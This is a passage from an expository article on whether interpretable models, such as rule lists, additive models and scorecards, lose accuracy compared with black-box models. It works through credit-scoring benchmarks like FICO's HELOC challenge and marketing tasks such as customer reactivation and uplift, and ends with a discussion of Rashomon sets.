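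According to FICO's announcement of the winners, the judges' score reflected how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took to go through them. A team from IBM won first prize with a short rule set, and the Duke team won a separate Recognition Award. IBM's prize is therefore good evidence that data scientists can use short rules quickly, but not that the rules were as accurate as the other entries.

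### IBM's rules and Duke's additive model

IBM's rules came from the column-generation method of Dash and colleagues, which builds a rule set by adding one useful rule at a time. Rudin, a member of the Duke team, counts six questions in the winning model. The Duke team later compared this method with its own model and with many others. It split the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, and averaged the results over all ten choices of test part:

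| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive model | Binned | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Ordinary additive model | Binned | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | Binned | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Binned | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | Binned | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| CART (a single greedy tree) | Binned | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
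| Logistic regression | Original | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| Dash and colleagues' rule set | | 71.1% | 0.621 |

"Binned" means the team binarised the numbers first. The first five models are too close to rank, since a typical model's accuracy varied by about two points between test parts. The Duke model was significantly better than CART, random forests and some of the neural networks. The rule set was 2.7 points less accurate than the Duke model.

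### How the Duke model makes a prediction

The Duke model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups of one to four related inputs. For example, one group covers late payments, and another covers how long the applicant has had credit accounts.

For each input, the program picks cut-offs as a small decision tree would, then learns how many points to add when a value falls below each one. The external risk estimate has cut-offs at 64, 71, 76 and 81. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768. Everyone with a recorded estimate also loses 1.094, so the total is 1.799. An applicant with an estimate of 72 is below only two cut-offs and gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269. The program doesn't allow negative points for the four cut-offs, so a higher estimate can never raise the predicted risk. This satisfies FICO's requirement that each input's effect run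 in one direction.

Each group then adds up its points and converts them into its own probability of default, r₁ to r₁₀, as if the lender knew nothing else about the applicant. The second layer combines the ten probabilities:

risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀),

where σ is the logistic function, b is a constant and the weights α cannot be negative.

The two-layer model is not strictly additive, because converting each group's points into a probability lets the inputs in that group interact. The ordinary additive model in the table puts all the inputs in one layer and does just as well. The Duke team preferred two layers because an applicant can see a meaningful risk for each group, such as late payments.

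Neither version is a rule list. To check a prediction by hand, a loan officer would have to look up points for 23 inputs and combine ten probabilities, which is why the team built an interactive web page. The model is also not a scorecard that a clerk can add up, since its points have three decimal places. In Lipton's terms from the first section, it is decomposable, but hardly anyone could simulate it.

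The web page also displays rules, which adds to the confusion. For one borrower, it reports that the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate is at most 63 and whose card balances are at least 73% of their limits. The rule correctly summarises the model's predictions for those people, 7.1% of the total, but the model doesn't use it to make predictions. The 73.8% figure is the accuracy of the underlying additive model.

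### The rule set's puzzling AUC

The rule set is only 2.7 points less accurate than the Duke model, but its reported AUC is far lower, at 0.621 against 0.806. The Duke team explains that rules give only a yes or a no, so they cannot rank applicants by risk. That is a weakness, but it cannot explain an AUC as low as 0.621.

When a model answers only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the share of bad risks it flags and the share of good risks it clears. Its accuracy averages the same two shares, weighted by the sizes of the two groups. The groups make up 52% and 48% of the HELOC data, so accuracy and AUC can differ by at most about two percentage points. A rule set that is 71.1% accurate must therefore have an AUC between about 0.69 and 0.73. Davis and colleagues' single rule fits this pattern, with an accuracy of 70.7% and an AUC of 0.706.

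The 0.621 must therefore come from another way of ranking applicants, or be a mistake. The AUC gap between the rules and the additive model is probably about 0.10 instead of 0.18. A lender could narrow it by estimating a risk for each rule, as Bayesian rule lists do.

The Duke team also objects that IBM's rules ignore late payments, the age of the applicant's accounts and how often the applicant opens new ones. The team expects applicants to distrust a model that ignores most of their credit history. Short rules can leave out this information because the external risk estimate already summarises much of it.

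### Were the black boxes at their best?

Rudin's slides compare the Duke model with the "best black box", which had 73% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80. All the models in the Duke test did better with the team's binned inputs than with the original numbers. Binning added 3.2 points to the accuracy of logistic regression and 2.3 points to that of XGBoost. Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost added only 1.0 point on the original inputs and 0.1 on the binned ones, so binning mattered more than the choice between these two models.

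XGBoost's large gain from binning is surprising, because boosted trees choose their own cut-offs. Its settings may have let it fit noise in the training data, which binning then prevented. If so, a better-tuned black box might have beaten 73%.

Davis and colleagues provide a useful check because they had no stake in the Duke model and found a stronger black-box model. They split the data into five parts and recoded the inputs by weight of evidence, which replaces each range of values with a number reflecting the mix of good and bad risks in that range.

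| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Bad risks it approves | Good risks it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 70.7% | 0.706 | 27.6% | 31.1% |
| Two rules | 70.9% | 0.706 | 21.8% | 37.0% |
| Shallow optimal tree | 72.3% | 0.742 | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| Random forest of 140 trees | 73.8% | 0.798 | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 74.1% | 0.810 | 21.8% | 30.3% |
| Neural network | 74.8% | 0.814 | 22.4% | 28.3% |

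Davis and colleagues conclude that the neural network outperforms every other model they tested. But its 0.6-point lead over the Duke model could easily be chance, because each model's figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Its 4.0-point lead over the single rule is much harder to attribute to chance. The shallow tree is 2.5 points behind the network.

According to the study's abstract, simple rules "accurately explain 70%–72% of the dataset". These percentages measure the rules' accuracy, not how often they reproduce the neural network's decisions, because the program learned the rules directly from the borrowers' records.

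The single rule classifies a borrower as a bad risk if the external risk estimate is below 72. A neural network using all 23 inputs is only four points more accurate. But the estimate works much like a credit score, so most of the modelling was already done in producing it.

HELOC is also a favourable test for readable models. Chen, Lin and colleagues expect most algorithms to perform about equally well when every input is already meaningful, as all 23 are here. Before FICO released the data, the borrowers had been screened for default risk by a rule that FICO did not publish. The last outcomes date from March 2003, so the data do not cover the housing crisis. A lender with raw transaction records and a mixed group of applicants could see a different accuracy gap.

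### Benchmarks on many loan datasets

Researchers in credit scoring regularly compare methods across several datasets. Bart Baesens and colleagues published a prominent comparison in 2003, and Stefan Lessmann and colleagues published another in 2015 that covered 41 classifiers. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports that the 2015 study found consistent AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.05 for ensembles of models. By 2021, boosted trees were the standard benchmark for new methods. That year, Gunnarsson and colleagues argued that deep learning was more useful for bringing new kinds of data, such as text, into credit models than for estimating risk from tabular data.

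In the latest comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loans and credit cards. The datasets range from 1,000 to 532,428 customers, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%. The one called Home Equity has 5,960 customers and is not FICO's HELOC data.

The winner, TabPFN-3, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge collection of artificial tables to predict one column from the others. A lender gives it data on past customers and new applicants, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights. The lender doesn't have to tune any settings.

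TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764. Tuned CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method, averaged 0.750, and logistic regression averaged 0.715. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets and logistic regression on all of them. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost by more than one AUC point and a 43% probability that the two are within one point. The original TabPFN, which is also pretrained, averaged 0.703, below logistic regression, so pretraining is not enough by itself.

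The closest thing to a readable lending model that Baesens and colleagues tested was logistic regression. They did not test a rule list, a rule set, a single decision tree, a scorecard with whole-number points or an additive model, so their benchmark doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a short rule list. Even for an ordinary bank scorecard, the loss may differ from the 3.5-point gap between CatBoost and logistic regression.

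One reason is that the benchmark rescaled the numeric inputs for logistic regression but didn't bin them, so each input could only have a straight-line effect on the log odds. Lenders usually bin their inputs, and on the HELOC data binning raised logistic regression's AUC by 3.0 points, almost all of that gap. But binning doesn't always help this much. The thin-file study used binned inputs on Taiwanese card data, and logistic regression still had an AUC of 0.719, against 0.775 for XGBoost.

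Logistic regression was also not always readable in this benchmark. For datasets with more than 99 usable columns, the researchers replaced the columns with at most 99 mathematical combinations of them, and no applicant could make sense of a weight on such a combination. One microfinance dataset started with 2,986 columns.

### Small samples and rare defaults

Boosted trees need many examples, so their advantage depends on how many records the lender has. Baesens and colleagues tested this by taking smaller samples from nine of the larger datasets. In a separate test on six datasets, they removed defaulters until few were left. Both tests used default settings for all methods.

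| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 customers | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of customers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of customers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 750 customers, CatBoost was only 0.4 points better than logistic regression. It was 5.4 points better when 15% of customers defaulted but slightly worse when 0.25% did. In the smallest of the six datasets, a default rate of 0.25% leaves about 59 defaulters, too few for trees that keep dividing them into smaller groups. A small lender, or one with a new product, may therefore lose very little by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees.

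A lender would give up more accuracy by choosing a readable model over TabPFN-3, which stayed ahead in every test. This weakens the argument that a readable model is good enough for small portfolios. The samples came from large portfolios, however, and small portfolios may differ in ways other than size. A lender would also have a harder time explaining TabPFN-3's predictions, because each one depends on the network's fixed weights and on the whole table of past customers. Baesens and colleagues ask whether explanations of such a model stay the same when the lender changes that table.

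### Good ranking with the wrong level of risk

TabPFN-3 ranked customers best but underestimated how many would default. Its average predicted risk was below the actual default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. CatBoost overestimated the default rate by 1.27 points on average, although the direction of its error varied. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points.

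Logistic regression does well here partly because the usual fitting method sets the constant in its formula so that the average predicted risk in the training data equals the actual default rate. Boosted trees and pretrained networks have no such guarantee.

The error in predicted default rates hardly affects how applicants are ranked, so a lender that only needs to choose the safest 70% can ignore it, but it matters to a lender that sets aside money for expected losses. With TabPFN-3's average error, a lender making 10,000 loans would face about 142 more defaults than it had planned for. The lender can correct this in a separate step, as banks often do anyway, by comparing predicted and actual default rates and adjusting the predictions. Baesens and colleagues say it is still unclear how well this works when there are few defaults to compare.

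### Models that combine a scorecard with trees

Penalised logistic tree regression, which Dumitrescu and colleagues published in 2022, adds effects found by decision trees to a logistic regression as extra terms. A penalty on the weights limits the influence of these terms.

The 100 invented borrowers from the earlier sections show why this can help. Logistic regression misjudged their default rates because it had to give high card use the same weight whether or not the borrower had missed a payment. A tree can detect that the effect of high card use differs between the two cases. If the lender then adds one term for borrowers with both high card use and a missed payment, an unpenalised regression reproduces the default rates of all four groups exactly. Each such term adds a line to the formula, so the model stays readable as long as there are few of them.

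The thin-file study's hybrid, described in an earlier section, keeps the correction outside the scorecard as a separate set of boosted trees. Its accuracy on the Taiwanese data is almost the same as that of XGBoost alone:

| Data | Logistic regression | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, card default | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| East Africa, has a bank account | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
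| East Africa, thin-file people only | 0.782 | 0.840 | 0.856 |

The hybrid recovers the lost accuracy by relying heavily on its opaque part, the boosted trees. For 65% of the Taiwanese borrowers, the trees supplied more than 30% of the prediction. In that group, the hybrid raised the AUC from 0.601 to 0.670. A lender using the hybrid would therefore still depend heavily on a black box for most applicants.

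The last row of the table suggests that readable models lose the most accuracy on people with thin files, meaning little recorded financial history. The AUC gap between logistic regression and XGBoost was 7.4 points for them and 1.9 points for everyone. But the study defined a thin file by low education, no phone access and no formal job, and the models predicted whether people owned a bank account rather than whether they repaid a loan. Only about 37 of the 1,559 thin-file people in the test had an account, so the AUCs are imprecise. The 95% ranges overlap, at 0.700 to 0.852 for logistic regression and 0.785 to 0.923 for XGBoost.

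The study also evaluates risk estimates separately from ranking. On the East African data, the hybrid cut the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.158 to 0.085. Recalibrating the logistic regression cut it to 0.088, so almost all of the improvement in the risk estimates was possible without trees.

### What an accuracy gap costs

Davis and colleagues write that four extra points of accuracy could have a substantial economic impact, given the size of the US mortgage business, but they give no dollar figure. To estimate one from their error rates, suppose 10,000 people apply and 1,000 of them would default. The lender loses $9,000 on each default and earns $1,000 on each repaid loan so, like the lender in earlier sections, it refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. The 50% cut-off that Davis and colleagues used on their balanced data corresponds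 to a risk of about 9% here, so their error rates roughly apply to this lender.

| Policy | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 1,000 | 0 | $9.0 million |
| One rule | 276 | 2,802 | $5.3 million |
| Shallow optimal tree | 272 | 2,543 | $5.0 million |
| Duke's additive model | 218 | 2,728 | $4.7 million |
| Neural network | 224 | 2,548 | $4.6 million |

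Compared with approving everyone, the single rule saves 84% as much as the neural network, and the additive model saves 97% as much. The rule costs the lender about $700,000 more than the network, or $70 per applicant. The additive model costs about $120,000 more, but that difference is within the error of the estimates. These amounts would rise or fall with the assumed loss per default. They are also based on the assumption that the models make mistakes at the same rate on ordinary applicants as on FICO's screened sample.

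Baesens and colleagues report AUCs averaged over 14 datasets, and an AUC alone doesn't determine how many defaulters a lender approves. It does if we assume that the scores of defaulters and good borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width. Suppose the same lender approves the 7,000 applicants with the lowest predicted risk:

| Model | AUC | Defaulters among the 7,000 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
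| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 425 | $2.75 million |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 374 | $3.26 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 353 | $3.47 million |

In this example, one AUC point prevents about 15 defaults and is worth about $150,000, or $15 per applicant. The lender could also use the better ranking to approve more people. It could approve about 7,185 applicants using TabPFN-3, compared with about 6,540 using logistic regression, with the same 374 defaulters. The gain is smaller when defaults are rarer. If 2% of applicants would default, one AUC point prevents about three defaults per 10,000 applicants.

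A lender with 2,000 applicants a year would thus gain about $60,000 a year from two extra AUC points, which might not cover the cost of running and explaining a more complicated model. A lender with a million applicants would gain about $30 million. Both figures assume that the advantage lasts once the model is in use. Benchmarks usually test models on random samples from the same pool of customers as the training data, while a lender has to predict the behaviour of future applicants, perhaps in a worse economy. Baesens and colleagues call for tests on later periods and on other lenders' customers, which would show how much of a one- or two-point lead remains.

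## Do simple rules lose accuracy in marketing decisions?

In marketing, a single well-chosen rule can predict about as well as standard statistical models, but a badly chosen one can be almost useless. The best evidence is on the narrow question of whether a customer who hasn't bought recently will buy again. Researchers have tested rules less thoroughly on other marketing tasks, and some of those tests don't measure what a marketer needs to know.

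Accuracy sometimes hardly matters in marketing because a marketer's mistakes cost less than a lender's. If a phone call costs $5 and a sale earns $50, a call is worth making when the chance of a sale is above 10%. An email that costs one cent is worth sending when the chance is above 0.02%, so a shop could email almost everybody if emails never put anyone off. Marketers also have plenty of data on what customers do, such as every purchase and page visit, and they can run experiments. A shop can leave a random third of its customers without an offer and compare sales, whereas a lender that approved applicants at random would lose a lot of money.

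### One rule about the last purchase

In the 1910s, catalogue companies dropped customers who had bought nothing for a year from their mailing lists (Artinger, Kozodi and colleagues, 2018, *Recency: Prediction with Smart Data*). This purchase-gap rule is a rule list with a single rule. Retailers and banks still use versions of it, which predict that a customer is inactive if the last purchase was more than a set number of months ago.

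The best-known academic alternative is the Pareto/NBD model, from 1987. It assumes that each customer buys at random, at a steady personal rate, until they stop permanently at a time the shop can't observe. The model uses the number of purchases and the date of the last one to estimate the chance that a customer is still active. A customer who is still active and buys once a week on average has only a 0.03% chance (e^−8) of going eight weeks without a purchase. For a customer who buys twice a year, the chance is 74%. A two-month rule treats these two customers alike, so the model should be more accurate.

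In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim compared the two at three firms, and the model did not win:

| Firm | Cut-off for the rule | Rule correct | Pareto/NBD correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer | 9 months | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 9 months | 77% | 74% |
| Online CD shop | 6 months | 77% | 77% |

The model did better at forecasting total purchases across all customers, where errors about individuals can cancel out. A finance department planning next year's stock therefore has a reason to use it, but a marketer choosing which customers to write to may not.

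### Sixty more datasets

Artinger and colleagues, including von Wangenheim, repeated the comparison on 60 datasets, 24 of them from retail. The others covered events such as hospital admissions, tornadoes and sports titles. Each method learned from the first half of the period and predicted whether the event would happen again in the second half. The rule's cut-off was half the length of the learning period. The other methods included random forests, logistic regression and Pareto/NBD.

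The rule had the highest average score, and the results for retail were almost the same as for the rest. But it was the best method in only 60% of the datasets. It did well where the other inputs added little information beyond the date of the last event. The number of customers made no difference to how well it did, which counts against the idea that simple rules do better only because complex models lack data.

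The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of active and inactive customers that a method correctly identifies. The statistical models used a 50% cut-off, which suits ordinary accuracy better than balanced accuracy when one outcome is much more common. This could have favored the rule, although Artinger and colleagues report similar results with the best cut-off for each method. A more important limit is that the datasets had five inputs on average and none had more than ten, so random forests had little extra information to use. A web shop may have thousands of inputs.

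Simple rules do lose accuracy in some comparisons. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts using MCMC, maximum likelihood, and heuristics* finds that the Pareto/NBD model beats simple rules at identifying active customers and the best customers, and at predicting how much each customer will buy. It also finds that the model's forecasts of when a customer will next buy are too inaccurate to use.

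### A cut-off that "seemed good"

The choice of cut-off may explain part of the disagreement. In *Timing Customer Reactivation Initiatives*, Holtrop and Wieringa (2020) studied a European online shop for greeting cards and gifts. The shop emailed customers who had bought nothing for two months, a period its managers had chosen because it seemed "good". Holtrop and Wieringa split the purchase records into two periods of 76 weeks, and each method used the first to predict who would buy at least once in the second.

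| Method | Accuracy with the usual cut-off | Accuracy with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everyone buys again | about 66% | |
| Purchase-gap rule | 66.8% (2 months) | 77.4% (13 months) |
| Pareto/NBD | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| BG/NBD, a simpler variant | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Generalised gamma model | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Control chart | 86.3% | |

The 66% in the top row is calculated from the study's other percentages. The two-month rule was hardly better than assuming that every customer would return, and about half of the customers it labelled inactive bought again. Changing the cutoff, the rule's only parameter, to 13 months raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Replacing the 13-month rule with a tuned Pareto/NBD model added only another 1.2 points.

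Holtrop and Wieringa chose the best cut-offs using the same period on which they measured accuracy, so the right-hand column is too favourable to the methods with a cut-off to tune. A long gap predicts best here because the test period lasts a year and a half, which gives even slow buyers time to come back. This doesn't mean that the shop should wait 13 months before writing to a customer. To predict who will buy in the next month, a shop would need a shorter gap.

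A single cut-off also makes different errors for different customers. The rule labelled every frequent buyer in the card shop's data active and every infrequent buyer in the CD shop's data inactive.

### A better model that fits in a sentence

The control chart, which Holtrop and Wieringa built and which won their comparison, comes from factory quality control. Engineers track a measurement, such as the concentration of tin in a bath, and step in only when it moves outside its normal range. Here the measurement is the time since a customer's last purchase, and the shop writes when this passes

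limit = μ + c × σ,

where μ is the customer's expected gap between purchases, σ is its usual variation and c sets the width of the normal range. Factories often use c = 3. Gaps between purchases don't follow a bell curve, so Holtrop and Wieringa simulated 5,000 customers and chose the c that kept 99.73% of normal gaps within the limit. The result was 4.9.

The expected gap combines the customer's own history with that of everyone else:

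μ = p(γ + x·t̄) / (px + q − 1),

where x is the number of gaps observed so far, t̄ is their average, and p, q and γ are estimated from all customers together. For this shop, p was 15.73, q was 1.62 and γ was 0.57. These values give the customer's own average a weight of 96% after a single gap, so the other customers barely matter.

The variation σ has a similar formula, and dividing the limit by μ gives

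limit / μ = 1 + 4.9 × √[(p + px + q − 1) / (p(px + q − 2))].

With the shop's values, this is about 2.8 after one gap and 2.3 after ten. For established customers, the model therefore reduces to a single rule, which is to email them when they have been away for about 2.3 times their usual gap. Someone who buys every four weeks gets an email after about nine weeks, and someone who buys every twelve weeks gets one after about 28. Under the shop's existing rule, both would get one after eight weeks.

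The most accurate method in this comparison was a purchase-gap rule with a cut-off set for each customer, which a marketing manager could explain to a colleague in a minute. It also came first on the CD shop data, and on the grocery data only a tuned generalised gamma model beat it.

The published version, *Timing customer reactivation initiatives* (2023), reports that the chart gains most where customers differ widely in how often they buy. *Ticking Away the Moments* (2016) finds that how regularly a person buys helps show whether they are still active. This helps most with customers who used to buy very often and have recently paused, the same customers for whom a fixed gap is most likely to mislead.

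### Churn and coupons

A phone company can see which customers leave, called churn, so it can train a model on a yes-or-no outcome, as a lender does. In 2011, Verbeke and colleagues compared several rule learners on churn data and judged them on accuracy and on whether managers could justify the rules. One method, ALBA, trains a black box, uses it to label extra artificial customers where the two outcomes are hard to separate, and learns rules from the enlarged data. This improved the rules' accuracy. Another, AntMiner+, accepts monotonic constraints, for example that more complaints never lower the predicted risk of leaving. RIPPER also produced short rules, but some of them contradicted what managers knew about their customers. A manager can spot such a rule before the campaign starts, even if it predicts well on past data.

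In a 2017 study, Wang, Rudin and colleagues asked people online whether they would accept a coupon in a described driving situation. One of their rule sets predicts that a driver will accept a coffee-house coupon if the driver visits coffee houses at least once a month and either the coupon is valid for a whole day or the driver is in no hurry and has no children in the car. A marketer can use this directly, for example by extending the coupon's expiry time. But the study measures how well rules predict stated intentions. Accuracy on redeemed coupons could be lower, because people who say yes in a survey may not use the coupon.

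Jung and colleagues tested scorecards more broadly, on 22 public datasets, limiting them to five inputs with points between −3 and 3. The scorecards' average AUC was 0.87, about the same as logistic regression with all the inputs and below the 0.92 of random forests. The datasets include bank marketing but also mushrooms and tumours, so the 0.05 gap doesn't show how much accuracy a scorecard would lose in marketing.

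### The trap in the telemarketing data

The bank whose rule list appeared in the first section is Portuguese, and its data are among the most widely used in research on marketing models. One column records the length of the last phone call. Long calls often end in a sale because a customer who wants the deposit stays on the line to arrange it. The bank can't know a call's length before making it, so the people who released the data warn that a realistic model should leave this column out.

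An analyst who misses the warning about call length will get an excellent AUC and a useless model. A rule list will probably start with something like "if the call lasted more than ten minutes", and anyone who tries to draw up tomorrow's call sheet from it will see that call length isn't known in advance. Boosted trees don't necessarily hide the problem, since a SHAP ranking would probably put call length first. But the analyst has to compute that ranking separately, whereas the rule is visible in the model itself.

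Chen and Rudin's list doesn't use call length, but it has a subtler version of the same problem. Line 5 covers customers with "one contact in this campaign" and no housing loan. The contact column counts every call in the campaign, including the last, so a customer who was undecided at first and got three more calls is recorded with four contacts. Before the campaign, the bank can't tell who will end up with one contact, so it can't use line 5 to decide whom to phone.

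A readable list makes this easy to fix. The bank can delete line 5, and only the last line's count will change. Nobody on line 5 also fits line 6, because line 6 requires at least two earlier contacts, and line 4 already covers customers with that many contacts and no housing loan.

| Customers the bank phones | Customers | Subscribers reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 6 | 11,700 | 2,924 (55%) |
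| Lines 1 to 6 without line 5 | 6,950 | 2,266 (43%) |

The corrected list selects 15% of the customers, who still include 43% of the subscribers. With boosted trees, the analyst would have to suspect the column, remove it and retrain the model.

### Thousands of columns that are mostly empty

Short rules are hardest to make accurate when a firm records fine-grained behaviour. For example, a bank may have one column for each of 10,000 merchants, showing whether a customer has ever paid there. Each customer has paid at only a few dozen of them, so almost every entry is "no".

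Suppose a garden-tool company wants to find likely buyers among the bank's customers, and each of 40 garden shops has served 0.5% of them. A rule such as "paid at Miller's Garden Centre" may be very accurate, but it applies to only one customer in 200. If visits to different shops are unrelated, a list of seven such rules covers 3.4% of customers and sends the rest to the final "else". A minimum coverage of 1% per rule would exclude all seven. Rules that combine shops with "and" cover even fewer customers. A linear model with 10,000 weights avoids this problem because it can add up many weak hints, but it has too many weights for a person to read.

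The usual solution is to group columns before or during training. For example, the condition "paid at any of the 40 garden shops" covers about 18% of customers in one line. Wang's method can join several age ranges or categories in one condition. An ordinary rule set needs eight rules to describe married or divorced people in four US states, one for each combination, but Wang's method needs only one. It also favours rule sets that use fewer different columns, so readers have less to keep in mind.

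Grouping merchants can make rules less accurate and their descriptions misleading. Unless a condition also counts visits, it treats someone who has paid at 12 garden shops the same as someone who once bought a pot plant. A person who defines the groups may miss the hardware shop where serious gardeners buy their tools. A program that groups merchants with similar customers may mix garden shops with a motorway café, and calling that group "gardening" would mislead the reader. A condition that joins 40 shops also counts as one condition in the usual measures of model size, even though checking it means reading 40 names.

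### Who will buy and whom an offer will persuade

So far, accuracy has meant predicting what customers will do. Marketers usually want to change what customers do, and even an excellent predictive model can lead them to target the wrong people.

Suppose a shop considers emailing a free-postage offer to four groups of 1,000 customers each. A sale earns $20, or $18 if the shop pays the postage, and every emailed customer who buys uses the offer.

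| Group | Buy without the email | Buy with the email | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a subscription they have forgotten | 90% | 84% | −$2,880 |
| Bought last week | 60% | 61% | −$1,020 |
| Last bought two months ago | 30% | 38% | +$840 |
| Last bought two years ago | 5% | 7% | +$260 |

A perfect model of who buys would rank the subscribers first and last week's buyers second. The shop loses $3,900 if it emails these two groups and gains $1,100 if it emails the other two. Improving the model's accuracy wouldn't help, because it predicts who will buy, not which groups are profitable to email.

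The subscribers in the example buy less after the email because it reminds them that they can cancel. Holtrop and Wieringa cite a study by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) of a real phone company that recommended better price plans to keep its customers. The advice could instead increase cancellations, because it alerted people that their existing plan didn't suit them.

The quantity that matters is the lift, which for a customer with record x is

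lift(x) = P(buys | x, emailed) − P(buys | x, not emailed).

The shop can't both email a customer and not email them at the same time, so it never observes the lift for an individual and can't calculate a model's accuracy in the usual way. It has to email a random part of each group and compare the average results for people who were and weren't emailed. A readable rule makes this simple because the people it covers form a group, and the lift is the difference between the two averages.

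Comparing customers who were emailed with those who were not requires a lot of customers. With 1,000 in each group, the difference between 30% and 38% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it is clearly real. The difference between 5% and 7% has a standard error of about 1.1 points and could be chance. If a complex model divided the same customers into hundreds of small segments, the differences within them would be mostly noise, so complexity may help less here than in predicting who buys.

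### Two timing rules in a field experiment

Holtrop and Wieringa tested their method in October and November 2016. The card shop randomly divided 16,790 customers into three groups. One group got no email, one got the usual email two months after each customer's last purchase, and one got it when the control chart's limit was reached. The email was a reminder with free postage on the next order.

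| Group | Bought during the test |
|---|---|
| No email | 60.0% |
| Email after two months | 61.6% |
| Email at the control chart's limit | 63.5% |

The two-month rule's gain of 1.6 points over no email could be due to chance (p = 0.148), while the chart's gain of 3.5 points is very unlikely to be. The difference between the two methods is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049). If it is real, the shop would win 190 more buyers for every 10,000 customers by changing when it sends the same email.

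The study's abstract gives the chart's advantage as 111% more additional activity and 38% more additional revenue. The 111% compares estimated lifts of 1.9 and 0.9 points, which Holtrop and Wieringa calculated with a type of random forest designed to estimate lift. Both estimates are smaller than the differences in the table. The difference in points is safer to use than the percentage, which is unreliable because it divides by the effect of the two-month email, and that email may have had no effect.

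The test also used a weak version of the simple rule. The shop wasn't yet convinced that an optimised fixed gap was worth trying, so nobody tested one. The chart would also have flagged every customer in the experiment within those two months. The test mostly left out slow buyers, whom the chart would leave alone for half a year, although a shop might preserve the most goodwill by not writing to them.

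Holtrop and Wieringa looked for customers whom the emails had made less likely to buy. For the chart's emails, the random forest estimated a lift of −10 points or worse for a tenth of customers and +14 or better for another tenth. A simpler regression showed hardly any difference in effect between kinds of customers, so some of this range is probably noise. Holtrop and Wieringa also found that customers in the two-month group who got their email before their expected purchase date were less likely to buy. This may be partly because two months falls before the expected date only for slow buyers, who are less likely to buy in any given period.

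Customers who bought only cards, and those who bought more often than average, were more likely to have a negative estimated lift. The timing rule could therefore exclude these two groups and still be readable. Holtrop and Wieringa expect that leaving them out might make the emails more effective. To test this, the shop would have to run another experiment and email a random half of the customers the new rule excludes.

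## When does simplicity cost accuracy or fairness?

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as arising when no interpretable model predicts about as well as the best model of any kind, and measures it by the accuracy lost. In the card shop's data, a purchase-gap rule with a good cut-off lost little accuracy, while on the 14 loan datasets logistic regression was clearly less accurate than the best black boxes. Researchers have tried to work out what separates such cases, so that a lender can judge whether a good rule list is likely to exist before searching for one.

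### Rashomon sets

The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class of models F and a tolerance θ as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f̂) + θ },

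where f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error on the training data. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the models in F that belong to the set.

The 100 invented borrowers from the earlier sections form four groups, depending on whether they missed a payment (M) and have high card use (U). A lender can accept or refuse each group, which gives 16 possible policies. The best one refuses everyone with a missed payment and makes 22 mistakes. Refusing only the borrowers with both M and U makes 24, and each of the other 14 policies makes at least 30. With a tolerance of 2%, the Rashomon set contains two policies, a ratio of 12.5%. With a tolerance of 10%, it contains four.

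If there are many good models, at least one is probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr illustrate this with a class of 100,000 models, 1% of which are nearly as good as the best. If 526 simple models were drawn at random from the class, there would be at least a 99% chance that one of them was good. If only 0.1% of the class were good, it would take 5,156 simple models. They call this example artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random. All the good models might use thirty inputs, and then no short rule list would be among them.

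Their basic theorem therefore assumes that a good simple model exists. Let L* be the lowest error that any model in the complex class could achieve on future customers, and suppose that some simple model comes within γ of it. With probability at least 1 − ε, the lowest training error among the simple models is then between

L* − √[(ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n] and L* + γ + √[ln(1/ε) / 2n],

where N is the number of simple models and n the number of past customers. A hundred candidate rules can form about 580 billion lists of five rules, counting the yes or no on each line. With 10,000 customers, γ = 1% and ε = 5%, the best list's training error is at most 2.2 points above L* and at most 3.9 points below it. But the lender can't check the assumption, because it concerns people who haven't applied yet.

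Another of their theorems proves that the Rashomon set contains simple models under two different assumptions: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and the measure of error changes smoothly from one model to the next. The larger the set, the more simple models the theorem guarantees. The theorem suits measures such as the logistic loss better than counting mistakes, which isn't smooth because a tiny change in estimated risk can flip a decision.

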